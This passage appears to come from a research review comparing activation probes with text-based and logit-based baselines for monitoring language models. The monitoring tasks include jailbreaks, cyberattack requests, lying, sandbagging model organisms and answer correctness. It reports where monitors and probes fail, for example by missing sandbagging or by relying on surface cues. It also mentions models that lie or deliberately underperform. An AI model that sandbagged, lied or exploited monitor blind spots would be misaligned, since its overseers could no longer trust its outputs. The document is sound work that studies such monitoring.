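They also moved probes from one model to another and describe the result as using zero labels, meaning none from the new model. But the original probes were trained on labelled text, and because those labels describe the text rather than the model, a text classifier could use all of them too. The transferred toxicity probe, which scores 0.952 on Qwen 2.5 3B, should therefore be compared with the TF-IDF score of 0.904, not with TF-IDF trained on 25 labels.

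### Removing the tell-tale text

The converse experiment removes the revealing words and checks whether the probe still works. Which method scores higher can depend on how those words are chosen. Lee and Kondor removed every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the transferred probe rose from 0.951 to 0.969. But this test removes the cues that TF-IDF relies on and leaves the probe's cues alone, so it overstates the probe's advantage.

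A balanced test set in which positive and negative examples use similar vocabulary is fairer. On that set, the probe scored 0.852 on toxicity and TF-IDF scored 0.706. On jailbreaking, TF-IDF stayed ahead, with 0.828 against the probe's 0.778. The first test could not be run on jailbreaking because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop. Removing predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper attributes this to reliance on surface cues, which is probably right but incomplete. A probe that had lost its information would score about 0.5, so something in the altered texts must still separate the classes, but in the opposite direction.

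A prompt's format may also reveal its label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format and genre of prompts separately, and found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts. Removing individual words would not have exposed this dependence on format.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) applies the idea to sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, which are closer to the concerns of AI safety. In these settings, the text that reveals the behaviour includes system prompts and written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

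According to the paper, filtering of this kind is already standard when researchers evaluate monitors that read a model's output. An unfiltered probe compared with a filtered monitor therefore has access to extra text as well as the model's internals.

Researchers can filter out revealing tokens by leaving out the activations at those tokens, or by deleting the tokens and running the model again. If they leave out the activations, attention may already have copied an instruction to misbehave into the activations of later tokens. If they delete the tokens, the model may no longer misbehave, because it never received the instruction.

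The same paper avoids this dilemma with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour. These models misbehaved without ever mentioning it in their outputs. The probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging it was 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89.

Even with a score of 0.51, the probe may have missed traces of sandbagging in the activations, as the deception probes did when tested on new lies. To find out, researchers would need to refit the probe on labelled examples from the model organism. They could then compare it with a text classifier trained on the same examples to see how much of any recovered signal comes from the internals.

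## Language models trained on the same labels

A probe that beats word counts may still lose to a language model trained on the same labels. Many papers leave this baseline out. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) trained probes on 5,000 labelled examples to detect whether a user's request contradicts the system prompt. On Qwen3.5-27B, the probes reached accuracies of 90.7% to 92.0%, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, which received a prompt but no labels. A simpler probe that was trained on the same labels but read only the last token reached 81.7%. Without a language model fine-tuned on those labels, readers cannot tell how much of the roughly 11-point gap between the first probes and GPT-5.4-mini comes from the labels.

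*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes outperformed larger language-model monitors at recognising harmful requests, but notes that the monitors were not fine-tuned on this kind of data or given a carefully optimised prompt.

### Fine-tuning, prompt examples and prompt optimisation

Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights. One common method replaces the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a single weight vector, so that the model outputs sigmoid(w·h + b). A probe uses the same formula, but fine-tuning also adjusts the rest of the network, which changes h. Another method trains the model to answer a question with one token, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and uses the relative probability of the two tokens as the score.

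Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 32 has 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A developer can also put labelled examples in the prompt, before the text to judge, instead of changing the model's weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tried this with 1 to 32 examples on a version of GPT-4o and trained probes on the same model. The examples did not help, and adding more tended to lower the AUROC for detecting harassment and violence. The probes kept improving with more labels and eventually beat the prompted model, most clearly at detecting false answers to obscure factual questions.

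Tillman and Mossing suggest that long prompts may have hurt GPT-4o, since the moderation examples were often hundreds of tokens long. They also put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They did not fine-tune a language model, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks. The probes might therefore not have outperformed a fine-tuned baseline on those tasks.

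Prompt optimisation uses labels to score candidate prompts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two optimisers in the DSPy software library. MIPROv2 generates instructions and sets of worked examples, scores combinations of them on labelled data, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. GEPA shows a language model the current instruction along with recent mistakes, and prompts it to write a better instruction.

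Both optimisers need a score for each example, so Storf and colleagues could not use them to maximise partial AUROC, which depends on how a monitor ranks a whole dataset. This may be one reason further rewriting rarely improved their monitors.

A limited search found no study that gives probes and automatically optimised prompts the same labels. Tillman and Mossing's experiment comes closest, but it used at most 32 examples and no optimiser.

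### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes and fine-tuned language models on the same labels. Both had to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training texts. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases and texts that a word-count classifier could identify from words such as "minor". They used the remaining texts to train probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B and to fine-tune Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

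McKenzie and colleagues also tested prompted monitors with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each monitor compared the probabilities of two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. This requires the monitor's output probabilities, but only text from the model being monitored. The monitors had no training labels, although the researchers used labelled development data to pick one of four prompt templates for each. This choice can convey at most two bits of information about the labels, so the monitors' results approximate B(0), the performance of a black-box method without labels.

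The test data came from six external datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts, and conversations in which a model uses tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which put them among the medium-sized language models:

- The probes did better than every 1-billion-parameter monitor, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, and the prompted versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.
- The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the prompted Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B generally did better than the probes.

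At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider neither good enough to act on alone when a false alarm would directly affect a user.

With equal labels, the probe therefore did better than the larger fine-tuned model but worse than the smaller one. The larger model may have done worse than the smaller because its training settings suited it less well. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the number of examples averaged in each training update raised the AUROC on the tool-use development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned nothing larger than 12 billion parameters, so the comparison lacks a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which would have matched the probe in both labels and underlying model.

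GPT-4o also labelled the test data by reading the text, so the labels depend on context. Given the same labelling prompt, GPT-4o would score almost perfectly as a monitor. The experiment measures how little compute a detector needs to reproduce GPT-4o's labels.

McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probes further on labelled examples from the development portions of four of the test datasets, to imitate collecting labels after deployment. Adding 32 examples improved the probes, and with enough examples they outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. But this gave the probes labels from the test distribution that the prompted monitor did not have. The same 32 examples could have gone into the monitor's prompt or into further training of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. McKenzie and colleagues list the lack of this fine-tuning experiment as a limitation, and leave open whether probes or language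 models would benefit more.

### The same labels across model sizes

In Anthropic's research on jailbreaks, the result depends on the size of the text classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about bioweapons, to train linear probes on a large Claude model and to fully fine-tune classifiers of five sizes. The largest classifier was as big as the model they wanted to guard.

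The best probes outperformed a text classifier that takes about 2% as much compute to run as the guarded model, but not one that takes about 9%. Larger classifiers did better still. So the gain from internals, W(n) − B(n), went from positive to negative as the text classifier grew, although the labels stayed the same. The data-processing inequality would lead us to expect this.

The design of the white-box method also mattered. A probe on the average of all tokens' activations did worse than the smallest classifier, probably because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average over a long prompt. Retraining the guarded model's last layer, which is far more flexible than a linear probe, performed about as well as a separate classifier that takes 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model.

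In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 stopped more attacks than a fine-tuned classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as many as a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, a difference that the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations would not show.

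Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two text classifiers did. A probe can therefore improve a text monitor's results without outperforming it. But when Tillman and Mossing combined a probe's score with GPT-4o's own prompted answer, the combination was not substantially better than the better of the two.

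### When labels do not transfer to new cases

Labels can also be of little help to a text method if the test cases differ from the training cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings that lead models to lie. They asked each model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with access to the correct answers. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, so even the final labels are probably noisy.

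Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, using about 5,000 examples per training set. Each training set covered half of the lie types. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it reached 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same models without training. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap between the two halves.

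The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. Training on one kind of denied ability helped them recognise a model deliberately playing bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The deception probes in earlier sections had similar trouble with new lies, so this weakness is not specific to text methods.

Larger models often did better with only a prompt and no fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 this way. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of labels, because Qwen is much larger than the Gemma models and was judging its own lies instead of theirs. GPT-5 also helped decide what counted as a lie, which may favour other strong models that read the same transcripts.

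Still, the result matters for choosing B(n), the black-box score with n labels. Someone who has labels can ignore them, so if a fine-tuned detector does worse than a prompted one, its score underestimates what black-box methods can achieve. When the test data differ from the training data, a prompted detector may be the fairest black-box method to compare against. Researchers can choose between the two without using test labels by leaving one type of lie out of training and comparing the detectors on it.

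The Gemma detectors are also hard to classify as white-box or black-box, because each one started as a copy of the model that had lied. Fine-tuning such a copy requires the target's weights, or a service that fine-tunes them for the user. But each detector received only text, not activations recorded during the lie, and answered with a single letter. For a comparison with probes, it is best treated as a text method with unusually good information about the target.

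When a copy of the model reads the transcript, it computes activations similar to the original's, and fine-tuning can use all of them. The activations are not identical, because Hopkins and colleagues reformatted the conversations and fine-tuning changed the weights. Even so, poor access to the target's computations is unlikely to explain the failure on new lies. A probe has fewer weights to fit, so it might have generalised better, but Hopkins and colleagues did not train one.

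*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that training a model on labels from one task can improve its performance on another. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to recognise users seeking help with cyberattacks, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the cyberattack labels improved performance 75% as much as training on labels from the agent task. Training data less closely related to the agent task helped less.

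Fine-tuning sometimes made the models ignore their prompts. After training on harmful requests, one model still answered yes to harmful conversations when asked whether the user was French. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

Martin and Roger also improved a monitor without any true labels:

1. The model reasons about each transcript and gives a verdict.
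2. Fine-tuning teaches it to give the same verdicts immediately, without reasoning.
3. The improved model labels the transcripts again, and the process repeats.

After five rounds, the model approached the performance of one trained on true labels. Judging a prompted monitor by its first answer may therefore underestimate how well a black-box method can perform without labels. More computation may provide some of the gain that appears to come from labels.

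### Probes and prompted monitors for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompted Gemini models recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes had 3,175 labelled training examples, while the language models received only a prompt.

Most of the test sets differed substantially from the training data, and some prompts were hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe the team selected computes a score for every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Although its training data contained no long prompts, it missed 3% of these attacks, while the prompted Flash missed 6%.

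The overall results depend on how heavily false alarms count. The paper reports a weighted average of error rates across nine test sets, with two different weightings:

| Detector | Error when a false alarm on ordinary requests counts as 10 missed attacks | Error when it counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
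| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |

The probe moves from third place to first partly because only it had a threshold the team could reset for the new weighting. The new threshold reduced false alarms on ordinary requests from 0.7% to 0.21% but raised the share of missed short attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%.

The paper also states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but in its main results that probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. The results support the claim that probes can come close to strong prompted monitors, but they don't show how probes would compare with a Gemini model fine-tuned on the same 3,175 examples.

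### How much cheaper probes are

Probes have a much clearer advantage in computation. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, about a millionth as many.

This estimate leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. That is reasonable for a developer whose model has already processed the conversation, but not for someone who has to run the model just to obtain its activations. Running Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as running the 8-billion-parameter monitor. A comparison that gives both methods the same labels should therefore also report how much computation each method takes to run and who already has the activations.

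More elaborate probes need more computation than simple ones, but still far less than a separate language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The Gemini researchers estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor.

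A cascade combines the two kinds of detector by running a probe on everything and a language model only on selected cases. If the probe costs c₁ per conversation, the language model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of conversations, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the language model and passes 5% of conversations to it, the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as running the language model on every conversation.

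In the Gemini study, a cascade had a lower measured error than prompted Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of requests to Flash, though the uncertainty intervals were wide and mostly overlapped. In Anthropic's test on real traffic from December 2025, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. This system cost about a fortieth as much as an earlier one that ran a fine-tuned classifier on every exchange.

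These savings make probes useful even when a language model is more accurate. But a cascade that accepts every input the probe classifies as safe will also miss any attack the probe misses, because those inputs never reach the language model.

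## Baselines that read the model's output probabilities

A grey-box method builds a detector from the probabilities of the target model's own output tokens. The target model has already computed these probabilities, so the method needs almost no extra compute, whereas a separate monitor has to process the whole text again.

One common score is confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.71. Another common score is P(True), introduced earlier, which comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. Asking "Did you lie?" instead gives a self-report baseline for lie detection.

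### The margin and its threshold

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, its margin is the difference between two logits:

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model computes each logit by multiplying its final activations h by a weight vector for that token, so

m = (u_yes − u_no)·h

The margin between the "yes" and "no" logits is a linear probe on the last layer whose weights come from the model's original training instead of labelled examples. It equals log(p_yes / p_no), so anyone who can see the two probabilities can calculate it.

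If the model can answer only with these two words and always chooses the likelier one, it answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. Suppose three valid arguments have margins of 5.1, 4.6 and 4.2, and three invalid ones have margins of 4.4, 3.1 and 2.7. The model says "yes" to all six, so its accuracy is 50%. But valid arguments have the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from zero to 3.5 would classify five of the six correctly.

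### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. They used 600 short logic problems built from 30 proof structures. Each problem paired a conclusion that followed from the premises with one made invalid by a small edit. They asked the model whether each conclusion followed, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times.

Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but the margins still ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe whose layer was chosen by nested cross-validation reached 0.964 on proof structures left out of its training.

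Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single number, the threshold, on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Larger models had much less to gain:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
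| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. In the paper's table, the 8B model already had 94.3% accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no", so the fitted threshold does not explain the rise from 85% to 94% that the paper attributes to it. The model's written answers scored lower mainly because 113 of them contained neither word.

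Fitting the threshold used 1,160 labelled conclusions, far more than necessary. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%, and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. This kind of information would rarely be available in safety monitoring, where the share of harmful cases is usually small and unknown. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and largely preserved the ranking.

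The threshold also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted for one wording worked only partly for another, so a grey-box baseline needs a new threshold when the prompt changes, unless it is scored by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold.

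The probe's remaining lead of 0.076 reflects access to labels as well as internals. The probe used more than a thousand labelled examples, while the margin used none. Some of the probe's signal also came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe on activations computed without the premises still scored 0.817. Because the labels depend on the context, a more capable model can find the answer in the text. The 4B model's written answers were right 93.2% of the time without any labels, compared with 89.8% for the probe on the 0.6B model.

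### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Read the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | None |

"Concealed" here means that the activations separate right from wrong answers along a direction that is not reflected in the "yes" and "no" logits. It does not mean that the model is hiding anything on purpose.

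Real results often fall between these cases. In a second task, an ant moves around a grid and the 0.6B model judges whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone didn't reveal whether it was right. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so both showed little signal. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of nearly 0.12 is larger than the gap on the logic problems, so the miscalibration explanation doesn't apply to every task.

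In a fourth pattern, the ranking is backwards. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Reversing the margin's sign would fix this, which no threshold can do, but as with contrast-consistent search, that requires knowing that the sign is wrong.

The "absent" verdict depends on the probe, since more labels or a more flexible classifier might find something the probe missed. Whether information counts as "concealed" depends on how much of the output the grey-box method reads. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than h has dimensions, so someone with all the logits and the output weights could in principle solve for h, which would make grey-box access almost the same as white-box access to the last layer.

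Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured what lies between these extremes. They asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object, then trained linear probes on the activations and on various numbers of logits, with the same labels for each. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they predicted whether the object was large or small, where guessing gives 0.50:

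| Input to the probe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" logits | 0.56 |
| Simulated service that reveals the top 20 logits per query | 0.67 |
| Several hundred logits | 0.87 |
| Activations at the best layer | 0.89 |

Object size appears hidden when only two logits are available, but several hundred logits provide almost all of the information without activations. The 20-logit limit is realistic because many commercial services reveal about that many, according to Fedzechkina and colleagues. Access to internals could therefore help outside users substantially, even where it adds almost nothing for someone with the complete output. These were simple visual properties, and logits may contain less information about whether a model is lying.

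### Free answers and heuristic labels

The logic task requires the model to give its verdict in one word, but in most studies of wrong answers the model writes freely. Villuri and colleagues also tested free writing by having models write their own conclusions to the logic problems. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

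In transfer tests with keyword-based correctness labels, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. After two language-model judges relabelled the answers, the features scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818 for the 4B model under a strict standard of correctness. Under a lenient standard, the features scored 0.970 and the probes 0.837. Adding the activations to the features did not help.

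These small models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a reader could recognise many wrong answers from their form. A probe on the answer's tokens can detect the same properties. Without the ten-feature baseline, the probe's score would look like evidence that the model internally represented its answer as wrong.

Labelling answers by keyword made the problem worse. If the right conclusion is "the module passes its tests" and the model writes "the module fails its tests", most of the keywords match, so a heuristic may count the answer as correct. A probe that detects those keywords will then appear to detect correctness, even on new problems, if the same heuristic labels them. When the judges relabelled the answers under the strict standard, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers first labelled correct did not meet it.

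Better models rarely write fragments, so ten surface features would probably do worse on their answers. Villuri and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on two synthetic tasks in English. Their results show that free-answer studies need a text baseline and careful labels, but they don't show that larger models' activations add nothing on realistic tasks.

### Confidence and probes on trivia questions

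*Detection Without Correction* compared probes with output confidence, the length-adjusted probability of the answer, on 500 real trivia questions. Only the probes used labels, and the paper reported their best layer and token position.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
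| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text gives six such models and a largest gap of 0.157, but its results show five and 0.101. A method with no labels therefore beat one that had both labels and activations, which is the reverse of the usual unfair comparison. The probes were at a disadvantage because they read only the first five positions of each answer, while confidence used every token. With 500 questions, the gaps of two or three points could be noise.

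The probe's main advantage is that it gives a signal before the model writes anything. The AUROCs at that point were modest, at 0.663 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen. In both models the signal was stronger before the first token than four tokens later (p = 0.012 and p = 0.038). The paper states that the Pythia result survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, but neither result does, because that would require a p-value of about 0.007 or less.

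Before the model writes its answer, it has already computed a probability for every possible first token. The paper's argument that output-based methods can't work this early therefore applies to confidence in a finished answer, but not to these probabilities. A fair test would train a classifier on them, using the probe's labels. It should also include features of the question, because in Villuri and colleagues' free-answer experiments, four measures of a problem's difficulty, such as its number of premises, beat every probe applied before the answer.

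### Claims of hidden knowledge

Several well-known papers argue that models know more than they express. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They found that the most informative tokens were those of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Reading those tokens often improved the output-based scores too, but the probes stayed ahead:

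| Model and dataset | Best untrained output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Only the probes had training labels. The largest gaps are on WinoBias, where a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. If the models mostly err on sentences that go against the stereotype, a text classifier trained on the same labels could learn to predict the errors.

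Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, which gives a better idea of what the labels contributed because the probes had no training labels for the target task. These probes rarely beat the best untrained output score, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. This was true even though the researchers used the target dataset to choose each probe's layer and token, and counted reversed rankings as successes.

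Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made a similar unmatched comparison in *Correctness Is a Direction*. A direction computed from 50 labelled questions had an AUROC of 0.693 for spotting correct answers, against 0.578 for the model's output probabilities, used without training. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its authors may well have changed their conclusion.

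In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) make the best case for hidden knowledge. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the right answer if it was missing. They measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question. For "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", Gemma's probabilities strongly favoured the wrong answer, BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. P(True) ordered five of the eight pairs of answers correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

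On average, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because subtracting the same number from every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. The labels also couldn't have taught the probe the facts, because Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test. The probe may have learned some general cues, such as which names sound plausible for a book's author. But the knowledge of who makes the Volvo B58 most likely came from the model, so this is good evidence that the activations contain facts that the model often fails to state.

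It is weaker evidence that nobody could extract those facts from the output. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and about 200 more were used to choose its layer. The three output-based scores (the answer's probability, its length-adjusted version and P(True)) were not trained. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible score based on output probabilities. A logistic regression combining their three scores would be one such score, and they had the labels to fit it.

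The gap also varied from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama, where P(True) did much better than the other two output scores. So the way one asks the model matters a great deal, and adding labelled examples to the P(True) prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) included label-free methods that read activations, which makes the role of labels easier to see. On HaluBench, a set of questions and answers from several fields, two trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B, while every label-free method was near chance, including those that read activations. It is less clear whether labels without activations would have been enough, because the paper's text baseline was an untrained measure of word overlap. On another dataset, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, with or without labels.

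A matched grey-box baseline is easy to build. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a logistic regression on summaries of an answer's token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum, variance and trend. *Confidence Without Cause* used an entropy baseline of this kind. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version adds only about two milliseconds per prompt, so running time is no reason to leave it out.

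## Probes on a different model's activations

A probe's lead over a text classifier may come from having a large language model process the text, which another model could perhaps do equally well. A cross-model probe tests this by keeping the labels and the type of classifier fixed and changing only whose activations the classifier reads:

1. Collect texts and label each one for something about the target model, such as whether it answered a question correctly.
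2. Run the texts through the target and train a probe on its activations (the self-probe).
3. Run the same texts through another model and train the same kind of probe on that model's activations, still using the labels about the target.
4. Test both probes on new texts.

If the cross-model probe does as well as the self-probe, the signal can be detected without the target's activations. The cross-model probe uses neither the target's weights nor its activations, so it is a black-box method with respect to the target, and its score can serve as B(n), the black-box score with n labels. An auditor with enough labels and an open-weight model could use such a probe on transcripts from a closed model.

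### Three levels of access with the same labels

In an early comparison of this kind, *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained three detectors to predict whether a target model's answer was correct. The white-box detector used the target's activations and summaries of its token probabilities, while the grey-box detector used only the summaries. The black-box detector used the activations and token probabilities of a different model that read the same question and answer. Gemma 7B read the two Llama models' answers, and Llama 2 7B read Gemma's.

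The AUROCs below are averages over two question-answering datasets, a translation task, and a multiple-choice test. The first column uses the best score from an untrained method on each task.

| Target | Best untrained score | Grey-box | Another model's activations | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.725 | 0.824 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.764 | 0.805 |

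The detector that read another model's activations beat the white-box detector in five of the twelve cases, including all four with Llama 2. On Llama 2's trivia answers, it scored 0.925 against the white-box detector's 0.897. For Llama 3, the white-box detector led on every task, by 0.024 to 0.064. Across all twelve cases, the white-box detector averaged 0.061 more than the best untrained score. The other detector, which had no access to the target model, achieved about four fifths of that gain.

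Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so it helps to process the answer with a model that encodes more facts. Liu and colleagues kept the target model fixed and found that the detector improved when they used a larger model to process the target's answers.

### When the outside model is a better reader

Differences in how well models process text limit what a cross-model probe can show. The target may have private information even if the two probes tie, because a stronger outside model may make up for lacking that information by extracting more from the text. A lead for the self-probe doesn't prove that the target has private information, since the target may simply process the text better.

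A crossed design helps with this. Researchers take two models, A and B, and use each to predict both. If AB is the score when A predicts B, the average self-advantage is

½[(AA − BA) + (BB − AB)]

Any advantage A has from being a better reader cancels out if it is the same size on both targets, but not if it is larger on one.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran this experiment with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data. They fine-tuned copies of both models to predict whether A would answer a trivia question correctly, and did the same for B. When predicting A, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. When predicting B, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. On average, starting from the model being predicted raised the AUROC by 0.013.

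In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made similar comparisons with larger models, again fine-tuning the models instead of training probes. When given Llama 3 70B's answers to exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B correctly classified 84.4% of them as right or wrong, and Llama itself correctly classified 80.7%. Qwen could also answer more of the questions correctly. To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid Llama's answers and had both models predict whether Llama would get each question right. Llama's predictions were then correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

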